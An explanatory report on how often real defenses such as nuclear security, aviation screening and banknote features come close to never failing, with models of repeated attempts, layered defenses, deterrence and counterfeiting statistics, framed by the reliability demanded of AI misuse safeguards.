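# When real-world defenses come close to perfect reliability, and whether defenses against AI-enabled threats can

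## What near-perfect reliability means and how much of it is needed

A security defense, such as a vault, a watermark or a password check, keeps an opponent from taking, faking or misusing something. Most defenses fail some of the time, and their owners plan for the failures. A few have come close to never failing, and some people who work on AI risk now say they need that standard. In June 2025 OpenAI expected its coming models to be able to help novices make known biological weapons. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that 99% performance in detecting and preventing harmful use would not be sufficient, nor would "one in 100,000". The company needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Older fields offer some evidence on whether defenders ever reach that standard, and how.

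Three defenses stand out for their reliability. States keep their nuclear weapons behind guards, fences and coded locks, and nobody has publicly documented the theft of one. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, know of no terrorists who acquired a nuclear weapon in the fifteen years after a congressional commission warned of the danger. Central banks print notes that are hard to copy and easy to check; the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 14 detected counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in 2025. Hijackers seized 305 aircraft worldwide between 1968 and 1972 but very few after 2001, when governments tightened screening and airlines reinforced cockpit doors, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*.

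Other defenses sometimes fail. Criminals break into computer networks, and users get around the safeguards on AI models. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn counts about 20 well-documented cases in which thieves and smugglers obtained plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Three measures that people confuse

In this report, an attempt is one serious effort to defeat a defense, and a breach is an attempt that succeeds. The stopping rate is the share of attempts that the defense stops. It is the most direct measure of a defense, but also the hardest to obtain, because it requires counting all attempts, including those that attackers abandoned before anyone noticed.

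The ECB's figure of 14 parts per million (ppm) measures prevalence, the share of bad items among all items in use. Prevalence is weak evidence of the stopping rate. The ECB counted about 444,000 counterfeits in 2025. If forgers had printed only that many and passed every one in a shop before a bank caught it, the stopping rate at the till would have been zero, but the prevalence would still have been 14 ppm. Prevalence can be low because checks work, because few people forge, or just because tens of billions of genuine notes are in use.

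The nuclear record is of a third kind, the absence of any known breach. That absence could mean that the defense stopped every attempt, that nobody tested it, or that it failed without anyone finding out. A veteran of US nuclear security told Bunn that before 1973 the country had never lost a weapon only because no one had tried to take one. The record also depends on what counts as a breach. The US military never recovered six of the weapons involved in its nuclear accidents, according to Task & Purpose, but they were lost rather than stolen.

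Which measure of reliability matters depends on how the harm adds up. Counterfeits do damage roughly in proportion to their number, so the useful measure is the expected number of breaches. Going by the ECB's breakdown by denomination, the counterfeits found in 2025 had a total face value of about €23 million, spread over a whole currency area. A small and stable prevalence is a success, and a central bank can reasonably stop short of zero. With nuclear weapons, most of the harm could come with the first breach, so the useful measure is the probability that there is ever a breach at all. Losing one warhead out of 5,000 would be a serious failure, even though the state had kept 99.98% of its stock safe.

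### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose attackers make n independent attempts, each with the same probability p of a breach. The defense stops all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance at or below a tolerable risk e, the defender needs p to be no larger than 1 − (1 − e)^(1/n), which is very nearly e/n for small e.

The second column below gives the stopping rate a defender needs to keep the total risk at 1%. The other two columns give the chance of at least one breach at the two performance levels that Heidecke rejected, treating those levels as stopping rates.

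| Serious attempts | Stopping rate needed for 1% total risk | Total risk if the defense stops 99% | Total risk if it stops 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.999% | above 99.9% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.99999% | practically certain | 63% |

So Heidecke's "one in 100,000" would do against a thousand serious attempts and would more likely than not fail against a hundred thousand. (A request to a chatbot is not an attempt in this sense. A weapons plot needs many answers and then materials and skill, so one bad answer is not yet a breach. On the other hand, one plotter can rephrase the same request all day.)

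Civil aircraft systems are commonly required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

The rule that p should stay below e/n does not depend on independence, since the chance of at least one breach can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The problem is the assumption that p is constant. Unlike metal fatigue, an adaptive attacker observes the defense and changes method or target in response, and a method that works once may work again the next day. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the attacker's advantages that one success is enough and that the attacker chooses whom to strike and when. It also lists advantages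 for defenders: they shape the environment in which attacks take place, they can watch their own networks, and an attacker has to get through every defense in the way. Still, the formula should use the breach probability of the best method attackers will eventually find, which may be far above the average for the methods they have tried so far.

### The number of attackers sets the standard

The number of attempts is the number of capable attackers times the attempts per attacker per year times the number of years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) builds a model on this. Let E be the number of parties who could end civilization and P the probability that a given one of them does so in a given year. Civilization then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E×y), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E×P) years.

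For nuclear war, Sotos sets E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he uses as a proxy the roughly 180,000 people who authored five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of the 180,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of making a civilization-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. The same formula gives 251 years for 2,755 such parties and about 350,000 years for two.

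These figures are not forecasts, because the one in a million is an assumption and the head count is very generous. Sotos's definition of E covers only people who can both make the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and five papers on genetic techniques do not show that someone can do both. But the proportionality still holds. If the number of capable people grows a thousandfold and their inclinations stay the same, the defense must become a thousand times less likely to fail per attempt to keep the total risk the same.

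AI bears on how much reliability is needed mainly because it could increase the number of attempted attacks. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, accepts that there are enough bad actors for defenders to assume attempts will come. She points out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly once someone has reached it, whereas the amount of uranium and enrichment needed for a nuclear bomb has not kept shrinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the cybersecurity evaluations covered by *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the lag is down to four to seven months. That paper distinguishes the lag between releases from the time an attacker needs to put a model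 to use, and people who have a capable model may not want to do harm with it. There is little data on how many attempts result when capability spreads more widely.

AI may also change the other terms. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split the risk of computer attacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They asked experts, and language models standing in for experts, how AI shifts each one. By these estimates, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but if the number of attempts and p both rise, the expected number of breaches rises with their product.

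Since that number is n times p, a defender can also reduce n. Cutting the serious attempts from 1,000 to 10 lowers the stopping rate needed for a 1% total risk from 99.999% to 99.9%, a far more ordinary engineering target. Deterrence, arrests, poor prospects of profit and difficulty in getting the means all reduce the number of attempts. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes measures that inhibit dangerous use of a capability, measures that block the harm once someone has misused it, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. A defense with an excellent record may therefore have a mediocre stopping rate and very few attackers, in which case copying the defense without whatever kept attackers away won't reproduce its record.

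### What each kind of evidence can show

A record without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Medical researchers use a rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none appeared in m cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/m, at the usual 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that one must also ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Combined with the e/n rule, the rule of three implies that a defender would need to have stopped about 300 × n past attempts, without a failure, to show by record alone that the risk over the next n attempts is below 1%. For the next thousand attempts, the defender would need a record of about 300,000.

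Littlewood and Strigini reach a somewhat milder figure by another method. An observer who starts with no prior knowledge and sees no failures for a period t₀ should put the probability of no failures for a further period t at t₀/(t + t₀). That gives even odds for another period as long as the first, and 99% only for a period one ninety-ninth as long. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), for example, there were no hijackings in the United States from 1992 through 2000, and then hijackers took four US airliners in 2001.

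Deliberate tests, in which a friendly team plays the attacker, come closest to measuring a stopping rate, because the testers know how many attempts they made. But the tests measure that rate only for the testers' own methods, and a real opponent may be more patient or more inventive. More testing does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test setup can be trusted. They want engineers to state two numbers, the reliability they claim and their confidence in that claim.

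Measured rates such as the ECB's can reveal a trend, but they cover only what someone detected. Before-and-after studies can link a fall in attacks to the date of a new measure, but it is hard to isolate that measure's effect when several things change at once, as they did after September 2001. Jeffrey Price, an aviation security professor interviewed in Recommend's *In 2023 Airline Hijackings Are More Fiction Than Fact* (2023), attributes the decline in hijackings mainly to a change in the threat: people no longer assume a hijacker will leave the plane intact.

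A case report proves that a route around the defense exists and often explains it in detail, but it doesn't show how many attackers tried the route and failed. A model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and one convenient assumption can determine the whole result. For example, if two safeguards fail independently, each one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that independence is often an unreasonable assumption in practice. Comparing fields can rule out a proposed explanation if a defense succeeded without the supposed cause or failed despite having it. With only three strong successes to compare, though, this does little to separate causes that occur together.

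### Three candidate conditions

Three features of the successful cases might explain their success. All three are hypotheses, and for each one, the defenses may instead have succeeded because few people tried to defeat them.

The first condition is a small number of targets, meaning things the defender must protect, such as warheads, cockpits or computers. An adaptive attacker looks for the weakest target. When there are only a few thousand targets, in known places, a state can afford to protect the weakest almost as well as the best. Nobody can do that for every computer on the internet. Some kinds of success don't require a small number of targets, as banknotes show, since there are tens of billions of them.

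Easy verification might explain the banknotes instead. Verification means checking whether an item, a person or a request is genuine. A note that changes hands many times can be checked many times, and even poor checks add up. If each check catches half of the fakes, and the checks are independent, fewer than one fake in a thousand gets through ten checks. But independence is again doubtful, because a forgery good enough to fool one cashier will probably fool the next.

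A physical chokepoint is a material step that every attacker must take and that the defender can guard, such as getting through an airliner's cockpit door. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* applies the idea to biological weapons. As long as the dangerous step still requires synthetic DNA, specialized equipment and controlled materials, governments can guard access to them even if the safeguards on AI models sometimes fail. The author expects this to hold for near-term biological misuse, but is less sure about a more distant future in which catastrophe might become cheap, local and fast to cause, and intrusive surveillance might be the only way to prevent it.

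## Models of layers, targets and verification

A defender who has found a chokepoint still has to guard it, usually with more than one defense. Each defense that an attacker must defeat in turn is a layer. Suppose layer i misses a share mᵢ of the attempts that reach it, and the layers fail independently. An attack then gets through all k layers with probability m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ, and the chance that at least one layer stops it is

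1 − (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ).

In theory, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and each further layer of the same quality cuts that share tenfold.

The formula holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that 5% of attacks have help from an insider, a person with authorized access who misuses it or falls for a trick, and that the insider can defeat all three layers. The share of attacks that get through is then 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth layer that the insider can also defeat lowers it only to 5.01%. Halving the share of attacks that have insider help would lower it to about 2.6%.

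The insider is one example of a common-cause failure, a single event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. Jones (2024), in the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures in engineered systems. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, and a tenth of those misses came from a cause shared by all layers, two layers would let through about 1.8% of attacks, three about 1.07% and four about 1.01%. This fits Jones's observation that adding more than two or three identical units usually helps little. Jones recommends building the units with different technologies and keeping them apart, with no shared power or control.

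Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose each layer misses 55% of attempts by the most skilled tenth of attackers and 5% of attempts by everyone else. The average miss rate is still 10%, but three layers now let through about 1.7% of attacks instead of 0.1%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. An adaptive attacker will also look for any weakness that all the layers share.

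### Whether more guards make a site safer

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Sagan illustrates common-cause failure with the number of engines on an airliner, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length. An extra engine can keep the plane flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If failures are rare and one working engine is enough, a plane with two engines has about 80% of the risk of a plane with one, a plane with three has 120%, and a plane with four has 160%. Adding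 guards poses a similar problem, since any recruit might be an insider. If one guard in a thousand is an insider, a force of 10 has a 1% chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has a chance of almost 10%.

Unlike spare engines, people also shirk when they know that others can do the job. They may also respond to better protection by taking more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. He sees the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Managers dropped their objections to launching in cold weather after an official reminded them that the joint had a backup seal, but the cold disabled both seals. The design researcher Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat any security measure that keeps them from their work, for instance by propping open a locked door.

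Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance, and added that hurried hiring could weaken background checks and training. But he showed that the conclusion depends on how strong the effects are. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely ineffective. Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. He also tried a case in which a lone guard is 10% effective and each additional guard, up to the tenth, raises everyone's effectiveness by a fifth. The table shows the combined stopping rates, treating each guard as a layer.

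| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each cuts it by 5% | Each raises it by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

No public data existed to determine which column is closest to the truth. Bunn thought Sagan's curve was the least plausible of the declining ones, because people experienced in guarding such sites use large forces. He also gave reasons why effectiveness might rise with the size of the force. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could decide the outcome, but one among twenty probably could not. A larger force can also follow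 a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe.

Bunn also objected to treating "effectiveness" as fixed. A force that reliably beats three attackers may lose to ten, so extra guards may mainly protect against larger attacks. Regulators deal with this by specifying the size and skill of the attack that a site must defeat, and any claim of near-perfect reliability applies only to attacks within that specification.

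In both men's curves, each guard is a backup who could stop the attack alone, as one brake circuit can stop a car. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought this kind of redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security. It does seem to describe a gunfight poorly, because guards win by acting together.

### A simulation of the guard problem

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms. The simulated site starts with eight guards and needs ten. Managers notice the shortfall in security and hire guards until it closes. With no other effects in the model, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

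When the model includes insiders, the policy backfires. Managers can supervise up to ten guards. In the equations of Ghaffarzadegan's conference version, the infiltration rate is 0.05% of the force with ten guards and 1% with twelve. Infiltrators strengthen the attackers, security drops, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards they cannot supervise, until the money runs out. The problem disappears if supervision expands along with the guard force. The result therefore depends on the fixed supervisory capacity and on the twentyfold jump in infiltration, which is assumed rather than measured.

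Shirking alone wasted guards without making the site less secure, though it made the insider problem worse. The apparent disagreement with Sagan comes partly from different assumptions. The simulation never lets a guard's effectiveness fall below 55%, whereas Sagan's curve falls to zero, and Ghaffarzadegan notes that the result would hold for any floor above zero. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, because the simulated managers cut back risky work when security looked poor. But they also took on more of it when security looked good, which used up the safety margin. In longer runs with no margin left, infiltration eventually brought security down, however weak the attackers were initially.

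There was little evidence for choosing between the simulation and the various curves. According to a transcript from Stanford's security center, CISAC (2017), Sagan later said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realize how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

### Why the number of targets matters

All of this concerns a single target, but a defender with many must also consider which one the attacker will choose. In a weakest-link model, the attacker knows how well each target is protected and strikes the one with the highest breach probability. The defender's risk is then the maximum of the breach probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, and spending on any other target does not reduce it until the weakest is equally well protected. If the targets are equally valuable and equally costly to protect, the best policy is to protect them all equally, and a given level of security costs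 N times as much for N targets as for one.

On a fixed budget, security deteriorates quickly as the number of targets grows. Suppose an undefended target is certain to be breached, and every $1 million spent on a target cuts that probability tenfold. If a defender splits $12 million evenly between two targets, each has a one in a million chance of being breached. With four targets, the chance for each is one in a thousand, and with twelve it is one in ten.

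Occasional lapses also make it harder to defend many sites. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly guarded on a given day, a defender with ten sites has at least one weak site on about 1% of days, and a defender with a thousand has one on 63% of days. An attacker who can watch all the sites can wait for a lapse.

This model depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can find the weakest target. If the attacker chooses blindly, the average breach probability matters rather than the maximum. The second is that each target needs its own protection. A software fix or a banknote design protects millions of copies for little more than the cost of protecting one, but a flaw in the design is a common-cause failure for all of them. When targets differ in value, an attacker will consider both value and breach probability, so the defender can reasonably leave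 the least valuable targets with little protection.

### What happens when both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance between attack and defense can shift even if neither side gets richer relative to the other. It uses the example of a wall along half a border, which gives much less than half the protection of a complete one because the attacker goes around it. In the paper's models, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first, because there are gaps to exploit, and then helps the defender once those gaps are closed.

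Their model of software flaws shows how. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random and independently of the other. For A and D up to N, the expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is

A × (N − D)/N.

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one. The number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion behaves similarly. The invasion has ten possible crossing places, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The equivalent of 1.2 units gets through when each army has three units, but none gets through when each has five.

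The pattern appears when four conditions hold together:

- full coverage of a point by the defender makes attacks there fail;
- the defender can afford full coverage of every point;
- at lower levels of spending, some points are exposed;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and success at one point is enough to matter.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor hits with probability P, the expected number of missiles that get past is A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is now the number of missiles and D the number of interceptors. With two interceptors per missile and a 90% hit rate, 1% of missiles get past, or one in a salvo of 100 and 100 in a salvo of 10,000. Doubling both sides' arsenals therefore doubles the damage. A solid wall of interceptors would change this, but the interceptors would get in one another's way.

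Near-perfect reliability depends on the assumption that the number of flaws is finite and that nobody adds new ones. Even then, the defender has to find almost all of them. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker still has about ten to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the model to AI tools that search for flaws, which in effect raise A and D at once. They expect such tools to help attackers up to some point and defenders beyond it, provided that defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Defenders also benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

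### Checking when forgers respond

Verification raises a different difficulty, because the effort that people put into checking depends on how many fakes they expect. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, model both sides' choices. A counterfeiter decides whether to enter the business and what quality to produce. Better fakes cost more but pass more often. The profit is

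f(v) × x × Δ − c(q) − ℓ,

where v is the chance that a recipient spots a fake, f(v) the share of fakes that pass, x the number produced, Δ the face value, c(q) the cost of quality q, and ℓ the expected legal penalty.

People who receive a banknote decide how carefully to check it by weighing the effort against the expected loss. They lose the note's value only if it is fake, their check misses it, and the next person catches it. New counterfeiters enter until profits fall to zero.

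In equilibrium, recipients never catch every fake of a note worth forging. If they did, nobody would forge it, and then nobody would check. Forgers make better copies of more valuable notes, but recipients check those notes so much more carefully that the chance of detection still rises. Quercioli and Smith put the marginal cost of checking a $100 bill at about a quarter of a cent, which suggests that very little scrutiny is needed to keep the rate of counterfeiting very low.

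When a feature makes banknotes easier to check, recipients spend less effort but still catch a larger share of fakes, and both the quality and the number of fakes fall. Higher penalties also reduce counterfeiting, but recipients then check less carefully and catch a smaller share of the fakes they are handed. Cheaper forgery raises both the quality and the number of fakes. Quercioli and Smith attribute the changes in US counterfeiting in the 1990s mainly to scanners and color printers.

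Their most striking evidence for easy verification comes from Canada, which introduced multicolored notes between 1970 and 1976. The rate of counterfeits found in circulation temporarily fell by 93% to 99%, depending on the denomination. The colors were easy to notice, but printing them also required technology that few forgers had, so the fall could be due to easier checking, costlier forgery, or both.

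The model works because whoever accepts a fake stands to lose money. A bank teller following a fixed procedure has no such reason to look harder at a $100 bill, so the model treats banks' detection rate as constant. It also assumes that forgers want a profit, but a state may have other motives. Quercioli and Smith attribute the best known counterfeit, a $100 "Supernote" that they say banks cannot detect, to North Korea.

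### When an attack is worth attempting

The counterfeiting model includes a simple form of deterrence. Even without checks, forging a note is profitable only if its value exceeds ℓ/(x × f(0)), where f(0) is the share of fakes that pass when nobody checks. In the model, nobody forges notes worth less than this, so checks would find no fakes among them.

More generally, let p be the chance of success as the attacker sees it, b the benefit of success and c the cost of failure, such as prison or death. An attack is worthwhile if

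p × b > (1 − p) × c.

A defense deters an attacker if it stops at least a share b/(b + c) of attempts, where b is the attacker's gain from success and c is the loss from failure. If the loss is nine times the gain, stopping 10% of attempts is enough, and if the two are equal, the defense must stop 50%. If the attacker loses almost nothing by failing, as when someone can attack remotely and anonymously and try again the next day, the required share approaches 100%, and deterrence adds little to what the defense stops directly. Expenses that the attacker must pay whether or not the attempt succeeds, such as materials or training, deter whether the loss from failure is large or small.

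The condition applies only to attackers who estimate p reasonably well and care about the consequences of failing. Overconfident attackers may go ahead despite bad odds, and people who intend to die in the attack may not see death as a loss. The condition also assumes that the alternative to attacking is doing nothing. If another target offers a better return, a stronger defense may only cause displacement, in which attackers switch to that target or to another method. The defender's own record then improves even though total harm may not fall.

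Deterrence also distorts a defense's observed stopping rate. It mostly discourages people who would have failed, so more of the remaining attempts come from attackers with unusual skill or little to lose. A better defense can therefore stop a smaller share of the attempts it faces and still suffer fewer breaches.

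## Banknotes: measured counterfeiting rates

Central banks count counterfeit banknotes every year, while most security fields have no yearly count of breaches. Police, shops and banks hand over the counterfeits they find, and central banks divide the total by the number of genuine notes in circulation. The resulting rates are very low, but it is harder to tell how much of that is due to the notes themselves, because the rates also depend on policing, how often people pay in cash, and which fakes anyone notices.

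### How a banknote resists copying

The first defense against counterfeiting is the note's design. *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown) describes the series that Canada introduced in 2004. Holding one of these notes to the light reveals a watermark in the cotton paper and shows how irregular marks on the front and back combine to form a number. When someone tilts the note, a thread in the paper changes from gold to green, and maple leaves on a metallic stripe change through the colors of the rainbow. Many banknotes also have intaglio printing, in which an engraved plate leaves raised ink that people can feel. A copier reproduces the picture but not these effects, because its ink lies flat and its colors stay the same at every angle. People can check these features without equipment. The ECB tells the public to "feel, look and tilt", and says most euro counterfeits have either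 no security features or very poor imitations.

A good copy also takes materials and machinery that are hard to get, including presses, inks and high-quality paper (Judson, 2025, *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*). Judson and Porter, in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation Worldwide*, consider high-quality paper the most important because cashiers and bank tellers often rely on touch. They concluded from talks with the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, that making and distributing a high-grade fake $100 bill could cost more than $50.

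Control over these supplies is partial. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007) describes forgers who used a hot-foil stamping machine and airbrushes, and reports that specialty inks and foils were becoming easier to buy. The Bank of Canada (2025) gave an award to officers who had disrupted the smuggling of counterfeit notes and note components into the country. Swindlers can also deceive a legitimate printer, as they did in the Portuguese banknote fraud of 1925.

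Central banks try to stop forgers from copying banknotes with ordinary office equipment. Canada's 1986 series included a hidden feature that prevents commercial photocopiers from copying a note, and a digital watermark that has the same effect on most personal printers and scanners. Moxley and colleagues add that machines able to read these codes took some time to spread. Some image-editing programs, including Adobe Photoshop, also block images of banknotes. By 2006 a group of 27 central banks was deploying systems to deter counterfeiting, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. Yet the RCMP found in 2007 that the vast majority of Canadian counterfeits came from inkjet printers. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* still attribute about a third of the 2025 total to inkjet printers. The blocks may have deterred many casual forgers, but the statistics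 don't count people who gave up when a scanner blocked them.

Cash-handling machines add another check, and the ECB has them tested to make sure they identify and withdraw counterfeits. Canadian banks, shops, casinos and vending companies spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines to the current notes. Commercial banks also send worn and surplus notes to the central bank or its distribution centers, where sorting removes counterfeits that earlier checks missed.

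No central bank reimburses someone who accepts a fake, so people have a reason to check. A food retailer with a 5% profit margin has to sell about $2,000 worth of goods to make up for one counterfeit $100 note, as the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) points out. But Judson notes that some American retailers would rather take a suspicious bill than risk a confrontation.

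### Repeated checks

A counterfeit that fools one cashier still has to fool the next person. The shop may hand it out as change, but someone will probably deposit it at a bank eventually. In the United States, a bank that spots a fake must turn it over to the Secret Service, which keeps it out of circulation. Judson considers commercial banks quite good at spotting fakes. For every counterfeit that the Federal Reserve finds while sorting notes, others have found about thirty.

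Secret Service investigators report that counterfeits rarely survive more than a couple of transactions, which gives a rough idea of how good each check needs to be. If one fake in ten gets through three independent, equally good checks, each check catches about 54% of the fakes that reach it. The checks limit how long a fake circulates, but they don't protect the first person who accepts it.

### The euro: counterfeits found in a year

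The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025) reports that 554,000 counterfeits were withdrawn that year, or 18 ppm. In 2025 the number fell by 20% to 444,000, or 14 ppm, one of the lowest rates since the euro's launch. The fall reversed a rise that had lasted since 2021, according to Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*.

National figures for the first half of 2026 are mixed. Germany's Bundesbank found about 30,000 counterfeit euro notes, 4.3% fewer than in the previous half-year, but the number of fake €100 notes rose by 61%. Its *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* (2026) also describes a slight rise in the share of very crude fakes, some marked "movie money" or "facsimile". The Czech central bank caught 351 counterfeit or altered notes in various currencies, down from 915 a year earlier, according to Novinky's *Padělatelé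 polevili. ČNB v pololetí zachytila jen 351 falešných bankovek* (2026). Denmark, which has its own currency, had more cases of counterfeit money in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Rønn's *Kontanter er populære* (2026).

The ECB's rate compares a year's finds with the notes in circulation. It is not the share of notes that are fake at any one moment. If the numbers are steady, the two are related by

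counterfeits in circulation = counterfeits found per year × average lifespan in years.

Judson's best guess is that American counterfeits last about a month. If euro counterfeits do too, the 444,000 found each year mean that about 37,000 are in circulation at a time, a little over 1 ppm. This estimate excludes fakes that nobody ever finds.

### The United States: counterfeits in circulation at one time

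Judson estimates the counterfeits in circulation directly, and only for the United States. In fiscal year 2023, the Federal Reserve found 7.6 suspected counterfeits per million $100 bills it sorted. Judson multiplies this rate by the value of the $100 bills in domestic circulation, which is uncertain because foreigners hold so many of them. If 40% of the $1,866 billion in $100 bills is abroad, the result is $8.5 million in counterfeits; if 80% is abroad, it is $2.8 million. Smaller denominations add about $1.1 million.

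These are minimum figures, since commercial banks remove most fakes before the notes reach the Federal Reserve. Multiplying by thirty to allow for the fakes found elsewhere would give about $80 million to $255 million for $100 bills. Judson calls this range an extreme upper bound, because crude fakes that people catch early do not circulate for long.

Judson then narrows the range by considering how long counterfeits stay in circulation. In fiscal year 2023, the Secret Service received $76 million in fake $100 bills that had fooled someone. About $6 million of them would have been in circulation at a time if they lasted a month on average, or $19 million if they lasted three months. Investigators' experience suggests about a month. For all denominations together, she puts the likely total at $15 million, or one note in 80,000, and the maximum at about $30 million, or one in 40,000.

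One in 80,000 is 12.5 ppm, close to the euro's 14 ppm, but the two figures measure different things. Counterfeits found in the United States in 2023 totaled $102 million, or about $89 per million dollars in domestic circulation if half of all US currency is abroad. This higher rate doesn't show that dollars are easier to forge than euros, because the ECB counts notes rather than their value and includes euros held abroad in its total.

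The older figure of one in 10,000 should be read with the same care. Judson and Porter based it on 2005 data and applied it to the whole world, with an upper bound of just under three in 10,000. Reporting abroad was poor. The Secret Service recorded $56.2 million in counterfeits passed in the United States that year and only $4.8 million elsewhere, but agreed that the true foreign amount was probably similar to the American one. Judson presents her new estimate as a significant decline from the old one, but part of the difference comes from its narrower scope and her greater confidence that counterfeits are short-lived, not from a drop in counterfeiting.

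Measures with the same scope each year are a better guide to the trend. The Federal Reserve's detection rate for $100 bills fell by 82% between 2000 and 2023, from 41.3 per million to 7.6. Over roughly the same period, the public's losses from counterfeits passed in the United States rose from about $40 million a year to $102 million, but the currency in circulation more than quadrupled, so losses fell by about 40% relative to the currency. The Federal Reserve's rate may have fallen further because commercial banks now catch more fakes before they reach it. Judson credits more secure notes and public education with at least part of the decline in the counterfeiting rate.

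### Canada's fall from 470 ppm

Canada is the most useful before-and-after case because its counterfeiting rate was very high and then fell by more than 90%. The multicolored notes of the 1970s had already brought down an earlier high rate, which was over 950 counterfeits per million genuine $50 notes in 1973. A color-shifting foil patch, which the Bank of Canada introduced in 1989, then protected notes against color copiers for about ten years.

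By 2000 forgers had home computers, and one in Windsor, Ontario, had learned to imitate the patch. His operation put some 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. People evidently stop trusting a banknote long before most of them have seen a fake. At the operation's height there were only about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes, but about 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes.

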